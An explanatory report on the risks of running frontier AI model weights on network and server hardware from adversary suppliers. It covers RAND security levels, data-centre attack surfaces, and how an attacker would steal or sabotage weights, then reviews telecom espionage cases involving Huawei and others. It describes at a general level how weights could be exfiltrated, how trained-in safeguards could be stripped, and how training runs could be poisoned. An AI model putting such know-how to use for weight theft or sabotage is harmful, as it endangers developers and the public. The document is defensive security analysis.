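# Security risks of hosting frontier AI model weights alongside network and hardware components supplied by an adversary

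## What is the threat when frontier weights are hosted next to an adversary's equipment?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, the weights take up terabytes of storage in data centers with thousands of components from many manufacturers. Some of those manufacturers answer to a government that wants to have the weights or wants the model to fail. American writers mostly have China in mind, and Chinese buyers have the same worry about American suppliers. An "adversary-supplied component" is equipment designed, made or maintained by any company that a hostile state could compel or infiltrate, even if nothing is wrong with the equipment.

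### Why a copy is enough

A stolen copy of a frontier model works as well as the original and costs far less. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, reproducing a frontier model requires the computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how that went into it. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which the report put at less than half a cent for about 750 words of output.

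The copy also escapes the developer's control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that developers train many of a model's safeguards into its weights, so whoever holds the weights can retrain the safeguards away. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, compare a stolen model to one whose developer has published its weights, because anyone can modify it and nobody can recall it. They add that a thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that makes companies careful. Theft is not a concern for a model whose weights are already public.

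Encryption can protect the weights in storage and in transit if the keys are kept elsewhere, but a chip ordinarily needs the weights unencrypted to compute with them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that during training, the weights and the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) sit in fast memory next to the processor. During inference, when the finished model answers requests, the processor must often load the weights from memory again for each word fragment it produces. The weights are therefore in plaintext in that memory whenever the model is being trained or used.

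Training creates more copies of the weights because hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, and operators save frequent snapshots, called checkpoints, to resume after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of existing standards, describes a checkpoint as both the recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. Each checkpoint travels from the processors through a server and across a network to storage, in plaintext unless the operator has set up encryption.

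### The parts of an AI data center

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data center into four zones: computation, storage, outside access and management. Most of the equipment in question is in the computation zone, and it is easiest to follow by starting at the weights and working outward.

Accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), are the chips that do the arithmetic. Each shares a package with its high-bandwidth memory, which holds the plaintext weights while they are in use. Accelerators sit in host servers, which also have ordinary processors, memory, disks and firmware (software that is stored in a device and runs before and beneath the operating system). The host assigns the accelerators their work and loads the weights into them. Without special protection, the host can read those weights.

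Network cards connect the servers. They use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Large-scale training depends on this technique for speed, but it also gives the network card direct access to server memory. Some cards are themselves small computers. Switches direct traffic between the cards. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the chipmaker's reference design for a large cluster, shows a network of 576 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,608 GPUs that continually exchange results. Each fiber link has an optical transceiver at either end, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. All data on the link passes through these modules, and Chinese firms are large suppliers of them.

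These parts, together with the storage systems, make up the data plane, which carries weights, gradients, checkpoints and user requests. A second set of interfaces and networks, the management plane, lets administrators configure, update and restart the machines. Its characteristic part is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's motherboard that can control the server remotely even when it is switched off. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC can change the server's basic settings, install firmware, control how the machine starts and cut its power, all independently of the operating system. NVIDIA's security researchers warn that an attacker who compromises BMCs gains a lasting presence on every system those BMCs control, and that this presence is often difficult or impossible to detect.

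The two planes are less separate than their names suggest. In NVIDIA's design, the "out-of-band" management network connects to the BMCs, the network cards' controllers, the switches, the storage equipment and the power units in the racks. It also carries management traffic for the network that joins the GPUs. It runs over the same physical Ethernet as the cluster's ordinary administrative traffic, and software settings in the switches keep the two apart. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

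A hostile component in the data plane is close to the weights, but it handles only the data that passes through it. One in the management plane would normally never touch the weights, but it can change the machines that hold them.

The remaining systems in the building are power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave them to a separate NIST effort but note that an attack on either can shut down the service. Because this equipment doesn't need access to the weights, it is more relevant to sabotage than to theft.

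Conventional security does not fit this layout very well. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models, and found that the standards were written for other settings. They focus on traffic that enters or leaves the data center, but the great majority of traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside it, in volumes that may be too large for the usual inspection tools. The operator also has to trust the network cards, the switches and their firmware. Few companies make this equipment, so a buyer who dislikes a vendor's security has little leverage.

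### Four ways a component becomes hostile

One possible threat is an implant, a hidden function deliberately placed in hardware or firmware before the buyer receives it, such as a secret circuit added at the factory. It could be in every unit a company ships or only in units for a chosen customer. RAND lists intentional backdoors in products among the ways to reach a model's weights, and Guo and Tomlinson name servers, accelerators and networking gear as targets for state actors who want to install such backdoors.

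A component can also be clean at delivery and become malicious through a later update, which inspection at delivery cannot detect. Devices commonly check a digital signature before accepting new firmware, but this only verifies who issued the update, and a state that can compel the vendor can make it sign a malicious one. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious firmware runs with high privileges and survives reinstallation of the operating system and, in some cases, replacement of the disk.

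An attacker can tamper with equipment in transit without the manufacturer's help, by opening it in a warehouse or freight depot, changing it and sending it on. RAND's list includes physical access to devices in other locations, which covers this kind of tampering. Buying from a trusted domestic firm does little to reduce the risk, since its switches pass through the same depots.

A component can also contain a flaw that an engineer introduced by mistake. RAND counted almost 30,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities of critical severity in a decade, across all kinds of software and devices, and attackers used at least 186 of the vulnerabilities discovered in 2022 in real attacks. Any capable attacker can exploit such a flaw, whichever country the maker comes from. A deliberate weakness can look exactly like an honest error, which makes intent harder to judge.

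The supplier's nationality matters much more for factory implants and hostile updates than for tampering in transit and accidental flaws, because a government can pressure a company within its reach. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, treats the present dependence on some Chinese-made components as a persistent opening for supply chain attacks, and recommends that governments identify those components and move production to more trusted places. That would reduce the risk of factory implants and hostile updates but do little about tampering in transit or accidental flaws.

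Chinese operators that use American hardware have reason to worry too. To show the scale of state operations, RAND cites 2013 *Washington Post* reporting that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of "implants", a term used there for both physical devices and software.

### Who the attacker is

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its authors, Sella Nevo and five colleagues, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, that is, distinct methods that could help an attacker get at a model's weights. They sorted the 38 into nine categories:

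- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

An attack method made the list if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several of them testified that secret cases exist. Adversary-supplied hardware has no category of its own. It appears under supply chain attacks (as equipment the organization uses), access control (as built-in backdoors), physical access and, when the hardware is just badly made, unauthorized code.

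RAND then graded attackers by what they can spend on one operation, from operational capacity 1 (OC1) to OC5, and defined a security level to match each grade. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reproduce the definitions:

| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker | Matching level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
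| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
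| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its opponent, or most of that opponent's operations, whereas SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of the system.

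RAND's hardware recommendations become much stricter from SL3 to SL5. At SL3, RAND calls for security-minded purchasing. At SL4, it calls for source-code audits of the hardware on the organization's devices and advises against trusting general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL5, the organization should develop its hardware itself or buy only from an extremely reliable source. The number of independent layers of defense also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

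These are expert judgments, and they are least reliable for foreign components. The interviewees largely agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed widely about supply chain attacks, physical access and side channels (unintended signals such as power draw or radio emissions), and more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One finding still seems fairly solid. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts thought hardware supply chain attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the physical access, manufacturing relationships or sustained presence these attacks require. The government of the country where the supplier operates may already have the manufacturing relationship. Adversary-supplied components therefore mainly matter for defending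 against OC4 and OC5 attackers, and a developer that cannot yet keep out a competent criminal gang has more urgent things to fix.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) now presents a design for SL5 facilities and claims that operators could build them today with proven technologies. The design is for running finished models, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the paper recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. Training is harder to secure because researchers change the software constantly and the machines exchange far more data.

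*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to cover training as well. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though this does not mean they endorse the draft. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is a set of additions and changes (an "overlay") to NIST's general catalog of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware purchases, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding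 to.

The draft's description of the attacker matches RAND's OC5 almost word for word: an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it, with access that their state has built up over decades. The draft justifies assuming such a capable attacker by how valuable it expects the weights to be. Its main use case is a company close to fully automated AI research, where a model speeds up the development of its successors, and it argues that a state would have strong reasons to acquire such a model or to stop a rival from having one. A reader who doubts that scenario should probably also doubt that every frontier model needs this much protection. RAND says its levels do not determine which models need which level.

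Thiergart and colleagues treat components as one of several problems, along with insiders, break-ins, network intrusion, side channels and malicious inputs. For suppliers, they ask for an inventory ranked by criticality, lists of qualified manufacturers, more than one source where feasible, and tests for counterfeits and tampering. They do not rely on those tests alone, and propose an architecture in which the weights would enter and leave the accelerator encrypted and exist in plaintext only inside it. The machines that use the weights would be confined to isolated "weight enclaves" with a physical cap on outgoing data. A hostile host server or network would then have access only to ciphertext. The accelerator would still have to be trusted because it handles the plaintext, and they say that current commercial accelerators do not yet meet the requirements of this design.

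### What theft requires

An attack vector is a single technique, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign will typically combine several. To steal weights, an attacker must meet four requirements. They need a foothold, meaning a device or account on the inside that they control. From there, they must be able to reach the weights in plaintext, or an encrypted copy and its keys. They also need a way to get the data out, and they must remain unnoticed throughout.

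A hostile component gives an attacker a foothold, but what the attacker can do with it depends mostly on how the operator has built the rest of the system. If the GPUs encrypt the data they send one another, a compromised switch between them carries only ciphertext and does not hold the keys. Otherwise, the switch may be able to read valuable data, but in NVIDIA's design the cluster connects to the outside over a different network, so the attacker needs another machine or person to carry the data across. A hostile baseboard management controller (BMC) is better placed to reach the weights because it can change what its server runs, but the attacker still needs a way to get them out.

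RAND regards the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a password or a design document. But size helps only if the operator limits outbound traffic or monitors it closely. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100-gigabit links between a cluster and its owner's network, and at full rate those could carry a terabyte in 40 seconds. Disconnecting the network does not remove the threat either, since RAND's list of attacks includes both gaining digital access to disconnected networks and planting portable devices on the premises.

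Staying hidden may be the easier part for a strong attacker. RAND notes that most advanced intruders, especially state hackers, go undiscovered for years. Even if the victim discovers the theft a month later, the attacker already has the weights.

Adversary-supplied components are probably a small share of the risk at most data centers today, because an OC5 attacker has plenty of other ways to get a foothold. An operator could remove every foreign part and the attacker could still bribe an administrator or exploit a flaw in a domestic product. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND warns repeatedly that money spent against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. As operators close the easier routes, though, these components should become a larger share of the remaining risk. Unlike a bribed employee, an implant is inside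 the isolated network from the first day, can work below the level at which most security software operates, and cannot back out.

If the component provides only the first link, the operator can still stop the theft at any of the other three. Doing so doesn't require knowing whether the component is hostile, which may be impossible to determine.

### Sabotage needs no way out

An adversary may want to sabotage a rival's model rather than steal its weights, by delaying it, degrading it, or making the finished model behave in ways its developer did not intend. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, not the model's integrity or availability. Thiergart and colleagues include both integrity and availability among their objectives, and say the choice of building requirements depends on whether the operator fears theft alone or sabotage too.

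Sabotage takes fewer steps than theft. No data has to leave the building, so limiting or monitoring outgoing data does not help. The saboteur does not always need to read the data either, since a switch can drop or delay traffic it cannot decrypt. Someone who only wants to stop the work does not even need to avoid detection. A component that would give a thief only a foothold may therefore be enough for a saboteur. The same is true of power and cooling equipment.

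Training is so sensitive to accidental faults that a single failed server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks, according to Guo and Tomlinson. They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error; manufacturers' tests miss many such chips. And they cite laboratory research in which attackers disturbed a GPU's memory and substantially degraded the accuracy of the models on it. In a building where hardware breaks every day, a fault caused on purpose attracts little attention.

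None of this is evidence that a state has sabotaged a frontier training run through its hardware. Accidents and laboratory results show that damage is possible, but not that a saboteur could steer a model toward a chosen behavior, which is much harder than degrading it. Current standards also lack common terms for events such as manipulating a checkpoint or poisoning a training run, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

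### How well protected the weights are now

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that protection of model weights varied across the industry. Some developers had committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders (RAND's SL3), while others had made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues also reviewed research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

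They also reported that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. RAND did count one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. As far as anyone knows, people with authorized copies leaked these models, and hardware was not involved.

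The absence of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, and slightly stronger evidence that theft on this scale is not routine. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. Most AI companies also do not have to report security incidents, according to IAPS. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, without a foreign government.

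Bengio and colleagues think a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing the hardware supply chain and the facilities would likely take years. They doubt that private companies can do this alone, since AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. In the meantime, operators will keep running frontier models on equipment they cannot fully verify.

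## What have the disputes over telecom equipment established?

No public record describes a theft of model weights through a hostile component, so the nearest evidence comes from telecom networks, where governments have argued about Chinese equipment for more than a decade. Most of the dispute concerns Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. Its customers let it install the machines that carry their traffic and often let its technicians maintain them afterward. AI data center operators depend on their suppliers in a similar way, although a training cluster, unlike a phone network, mostly doesn't have to connect to the outside world.

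### The African Union's headquarters

In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing unnamed people inside the African Union, reported that servers at the organization's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years, starting in January 2012. China had built and paid for the $200 million complex. According to Mail & Guardian's *How China spied on the African Union's computers* (2018), which retells the story, technicians noticed that traffic peaked each night when the building was almost empty. The organization then bought its own servers, began encrypting its communications and brought in Algerian and Ethiopian experts to search the building. *Le Monde* also reported that a sweep found microphones in desks and walls.

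The *Financial Times* independently confirmed the story a few days later. Huawei became part of the discussion in July 2018, when Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out in *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (The Strategist, 2018) that the company had supplied the main computing systems.

China's ambassador to the African Union called the report "absurd", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). Africanews (2018) reported that Moussa Faki Mahamat, head of the African Union Commission, also called the allegations totally false while standing beside China's foreign minister in Beijing. The African Union was the supposed victim, but it depended heavily on Chinese money and technicians, so its denial carries less weight than a victim's normally would.

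Huawei says that its equipment neither stored nor processed the African Union's core business data and that the organization's staff ran it. In 2019 a spokesperson went further and told the BBC that the data center facilities Huawei supplied had no storage or data transfer functions. The spokesperson's claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's own marketing, which Cave quotes as saying that the company's system put "all computing and storage resources" in the African Union's central data center.

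Still, the fact that Huawei supplied the servers does not prove that it stole the data on them. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) found no public evidence of a backdoor, a weakness planted on purpose by someone who knows how to use it. Nobody has publicly explained how the data left. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that the Chinese military could have broken in without Huawei's knowledge. British intelligence had already spied on the African Union in 2009 and 2010, before the new headquarters opened.

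A later breach at the African Union is better documented. Carrier Management (2020) republished a Reuters report based on a five-page internal memo about hackers who copied footage from the organization's security cameras. A director at Japan's computer emergency team confirmed on the record that he had sent a warning about the breach, and the security company Secureworks linked the traffic to a group that it believes operates from China. The Chinese mission denied any interference. The hackers used servers in an older building across the road from the Chinese-built conference center, and nobody suggested that they needed a supplier's help.

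The two breaches also differ in how the data got out. The transfers that *Le Monde* described were conspicuous because they ran at night. The camera thieves sent "a huge volume of traffic" during business hours, mixed in with the normal flow, and paused for lunch. The size of a model's weights may therefore not be enough to expose a theft, because a large transfer can be hidden in ordinary daytime traffic.

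### A software update in Australia

In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence officials had told their American counterparts in 2012 about a Huawei software update that looked legitimate but contained malicious code. Seven former officials gave Bloomberg detailed accounts of their briefings. A major Australian telecom company had installed the update. The code made the equipment record the communications passing through it and send them to China, then deleted itself after a few days. Investigators recovered only fragments and reconstructed the rest from informants and intercepted conversations. They concluded that Chinese spies had infiltrated the Huawei technicians who maintained the network. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leadership knew.

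Nearly two dozen former officials confirmed to Bloomberg that they had received such briefings. Most of what they knew seems to come from a single Australian investigation, so they are not two dozen independent witnesses. Only Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, confirmed this incident under her own name, and she heard about it after leaving government. Two other named Americans, a former chair of the House intelligence committee and a former State Department official, said more generally that China had tampered with Huawei's updates. Six of the unnamed officials also mentioned a similar attack inside the United States but gave no details.

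Two of Bloomberg's sources identified the victim as Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile carrier. Optus said it had no knowledge of the incident. TPG, the successor to Huawei's other big Australian customer, said its network had contained no such malware. Australia's cybersecurity agency declined to answer specific questions, and China's foreign ministry called the story slander.

In its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report*, Huawei asked why the sources had waited almost a decade and why Bloomberg quoted politicians and former officials instead of independent security experts. It also said that its service engineers cannot access or compile source code, that its equipment would reject a tampered update, and that operators decide what to install and when. These safeguards should stop a lone technician but would be less effective against someone who could get a malicious update through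 Huawei's own release process, and a customer who approves an update usually can't know everything that is in it. Huawei's security chief, John Suffolk, told Bloomberg that the company treats compromised employees as a "valid threat".

If Bloomberg's account is right, the equipment was clean when it arrived, and the attackers got in through access the customer had granted for maintenance. An inspector who took the equipment apart a month later would have found very little.

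### Huawei's technicians at KPN

KPN, then the dominant Dutch mobile operator, began using Huawei's equipment in 2009. It was considering letting Huawei fully manage that equipment and asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks. In April 2021 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* described Capgemini's confidential 2010 report.

Computer Weekly's *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks* gives a full account in English. Six Huawei technicians were managing the core of the mobile network from KPN's headquarters. Capgemini's researchers concluded that Huawei's staff in the Netherlands and China could listen to calls on the network, which had 6.5 million subscribers, and knew which numbers the Dutch authorities were tapping. This broke Huawei's agreements with KPN. The researchers could not establish whether or how often Huawei's staff had listened in, because nobody kept records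 of it and the software was entirely in Chinese.

KPN acknowledged the report but said it had found no evidence of eavesdropping and that no supplier had unauthorized or unlimited access, according to City AM's *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*. Huawei said no government body had ever accused it of acting without authorization. Because of the report, KPN dropped the plan to outsource everything to Huawei. However, The Irish Times' *Huawei could have eavesdropped on Dutch mobile network's calls, report says* notes that KPN went on to give Huawei several contracts for parts of its core 3G and 4G networks, and only later chose the Swedish company Ericsson for its 5G core.

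The *Volkskrant* journalist Huib Modderkolk returned to the subject in a 2024 book, summarized in PONT Data&Privacy's *Huawei accessed personal data via server room at KPN* (2024). Two unnamed employees of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD told him that the service had found customer and billing records from Telfort, a KPN subsidiary, in the hands of a Chinese hacking group, and that Huawei had access to the same records through a path KPN did not know about. If true, this would be much more serious than anything Capgemini reported, because it connects Huawei's access to an actual theft. KPN said its own investigation found no unauthorized path and no sign that confidential data had left its systems. Huawei said Modderkolk's conclusions were wrong.

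The Capgemini report is firmer evidence than anything public about Addis Ababa or Australia, since KPN, the operator, admits that the report exists. But it describes only what Huawei's staff were able to do. An unsupervised maintenance arrangement gave them that ability without an implant. Because nobody had kept records, KPN would have struggled to clear Huawei even if Huawei had done nothing.

### The data center in Port Moresby

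Papua New Guinea's National Data Centre is the closest parallel to a facility that stores model weights, because the government planned to store its entire data archive in one facility built by one Chinese supplier, Huawei. China's Exim Bank lent $53 million for the wider project, and AidData, which tracks Chinese development finance, dates Huawei's contract to September 2010.

In August 2020 the *Australian Financial Review* described a 65-page security review of the center, in an article that Kingsmen International Group's *Huawei data centre built to spy on PNG* (2020) reproduces. Papua New Guinea's own cybersecurity center had commissioned the review, and a contractor hired by Australia's foreign ministry wrote it in 2019. The contractor found that:

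- the core switches were not behind the firewalls, so the security settings would not detect someone connecting remotely
- the firewalls had passed their manufacturer's end-of-life date in 2016, two years before the center opened
- experts had considered the encryption algorithm "openly broken" for two years before Huawei installed it
- the layout did not match the intended design

The contractor judged "with high confidence" that someone could easily intercept the data. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

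According to the *Financial Review*, the contractor suggested that Huawei had kept security lax on purpose. The *NZ Herald* instead attributed the problem to underfunding and bad planning. In *Masiu*, the country's technology minister, Timothy Masiu, similarly called the center a "failed investment" and blamed inadequate maintenance funding and the lack of a policy for using it. He also said that the technology had been state of the art when his predecessors set the center up in 2011.

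Huawei's intent is hard to judge because the dates for the firewalls' installation conflict. If Huawei installed them around 2011, they went out of date in the government's care, but if it installed them for the 2018 opening, it delivered obsolete equipment to a national archive. The eight years between contract and opening would explain much of the obsolescence without malicious intent, though not why the core switches were outside the firewalls. The review's origin also calls for some caution, because Australia was competing with China to fund digital projects in the country.

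Nobody has reported a theft from the center, but few agencies moved their data there, and by early 2020 the government was calling the project a failure. If the review is accurate, the center was open to interception even without any hidden function in the equipment. The weaknesses were in the layout, the settings and the outdated software, and a competent customer could have found most of them before accepting the center. Papua New Guinea seems to have had nobody independent of the supplier to check for them.

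### Supermicro and the missing chip

Supermicro is an American company that makes server hardware. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added a spy chip the size of a grain to the company's motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. The Intercept (2019) quotes the magazine's defense of the story, which cites more than 100 interviews and says that 17 sources confirmed the manipulation.

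The denials were unusually blunt. Apple told Congress that it had found no malicious chips and no suspicious outgoing traffic, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its old and new boards, and the firm found no malicious chips, according to Menn (2018) in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*.

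Bloomberg did not retract its earlier story, and *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021) described a longer series of incidents. It reported that in 2010 the US Defense Department had found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handle startup. It also reported that hackers had entered Intel's network through a supplier's update site in 2014, and that the FBI had warned companies in 2015 about an extra chip on one manufacturer's boards. Supermicro (2021) called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident had occurred. Supermicro acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question, which it could not verify, and that it had since replaced the update site with a more secure one.

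Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, pointed out that one of the few named sources had disavowed Bloomberg's first story and that the second relied heavily on anonymous or secondhand accounts. Hackett also asked why no spy chip had turned up in public, and none has since.

That absence counts against the story more than it would against most spying claims, because a chip on a motherboard stays there until somebody removes it, whereas the Australian code could erase itself. The denials don't prove that nothing happened, either. Testing a sample of boards can miss those altered for a few chosen customers, and agencies sometimes have reasons to conceal an investigation. The main claim of the 2018 story is probably wrong, but some of the lesser incidents reported in 2021, such as the malware on an update site, are quite plausible. Even if Bloomberg was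 right about everything, screening suppliers by the nationality of the brand would not have excluded the boards.

### Attacks on and through Western equipment

The best-documented tampering with network hardware was done by the United States. In a 2010 document leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and published in 2014, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign targets, fitted them with implants and sent them on. This did not require the manufacturers' cooperation. Meyer (2018) observed in *Fortune* that American intelligence prefers to tamper with goods in transit, while China makes far more of the world's hardware.

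The NSA also broke into Huawei, under a program called Shotgiant. According to Bloomberg's summary of the leaked documents, the agency monitored employees' email, including that of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and looked for links between the company and the Chinese military. It also sought ways to exploit Huawei's products in networks in Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and other countries of interest, so a country that bought from Huawei to avoid American surveillance may not have avoided it. China's Ministry of State Security repeated the accusation in 2023. Huawei treats the affair as evidence in its favor, because even with that access nobody has published proof of wrongdoing. This evidence is weak, since the NSA has no duty to publish what it finds.

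In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Part of the code gave administrative control to anyone who knew a hidden password, and another part let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections. Outside cryptographers traced the second part to a change in a random number generator. The NSA had promoted the generator, and many of the cryptographers already suspected that it contained an American backdoor. Someone whom Juniper did not identify had apparently taken over that weakness for their own use.

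American and Japanese agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2023 about BlackTech, a hacking group they link to China. The group had replaced the firmware in routers, including some made by the American company Cisco, with altered versions that hid its presence. It first broke into branch offices abroad, then used their trusted connections to reach headquarters in the United States and Japan. Cisco responded that the intruders needed stolen administrator credentials and that the technique worked only on older devices.

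The largest case is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against telecom companies. In late 2024 the US government said that the hackers had stolen Americans' call records. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries reported in a joint advisory that the hackers had had great success exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and other network devices from companies such as Cisco, and that investigators had not seen them use any previously unknown flaws. The agencies also named three Chinese technology companies and accused them of supporting China's intelligence services. The Dutch intelligence services corroborated part of this from their own intelligence. According to The Record, they found that the hackers had access to routers at smaller Dutch internet and hosting providers but, as far as they knew, had got no further into those networks.

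China denies involvement in the campaign. The FBI said this year that the threat is "still very much ongoing", according to The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access to* (2026). According to AIVD, the Dutch services warned in October that Chinese attacks through edge devices, which connect private networks to the internet, would grow strongly in the coming years. Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* describes how a state actor compromised 14,000 FortiGate firewalls, an American product, before the manufacturer knew of the flaw. The actor later installed malware on the devices that interested it, and this malware survived the manufacturer's updates.

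### The supplier's government

Many supporters of bans think these incidents are beside the point, because a company that must obey a hostile government is a risk whatever anyone has found so far. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister when Australia barred Huawei from 5G in 2018, wrote in a memoir quoted by Bloomberg that the ban guarded against what might happen later. He wrote that his government had found a loaded gun, not a smoking one. As legal evidence, supporters usually cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which, as Cave quotes it, requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret.

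A second Chinese rule affects equipment more directly. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, explains in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that any researcher or organization with a footprint in China must report the vulnerabilities it finds to the government and faces severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. Nevo says the government then passes the vulnerabilities to its hackers. The Chinese state can therefore learn of unknown flaws, many of them in Western products, without pressing a company for a backdoor.

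Ren Zhengfei said in 2019 that no Chinese law requires companies to install backdoors and that Huawei would refuse such a request. He may be right about the text of the law. A Chinese company that defied the security services would still be likely to fare badly, and the secrecy clause means outsiders would probably never learn of an order.

Chinese buyers can make the same argument about American suppliers. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel service providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and in 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include more companies with access to communications equipment. A 2018 Australian law lets the government order communications companies to build new means of access, provided these do not create a systemic weakness. American and Australian companies have a better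 chance of challenging an order in court than Chinese companies do, but this does little to reassure foreign customers, who are often the people these laws were written to target.

The argument from legal exposure is sound, because a clean record does not remove a government's power over a company, but it doesn't help much in choosing between suppliers. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee reported that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, might not be free of state influence. A ZTE spokesman answered that this standard "would apply to any company operating in China". His objection was reasonable, and the standard would also cover the Chinese factories and offices of Western companies.

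No one alleges that the attacks relied on legal compulsion, either. Bloomberg reported that spies in the Australian case infiltrated the maintenance staff. The House committee described that route the same year as the attack, writing that Chinese intelligence need only recruit "working-level technicians or managers" and that the company need not know.

### Ordinary flaws in trusted brands

Critics of bans reply that a device's origin predicts little, because states mostly get in through ordinary mistakes in equipment that their victims trust. Salt Typhoon and the FortiGate campaign fit this pattern. *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (Vanderlee, 2022), testimony from the security company Mandiant to a US congressional commission, states that vendors have already disclosed and patched many of the flaws attackers exploit. It adds that Chinese groups made effective use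 of both known and unknown flaws in 2020 and 2021. Even in Huawei's products, the clearest finding is bad engineering. British inspectors found a flaw "of national significance" in them but did not attribute the defects to Chinese interference, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

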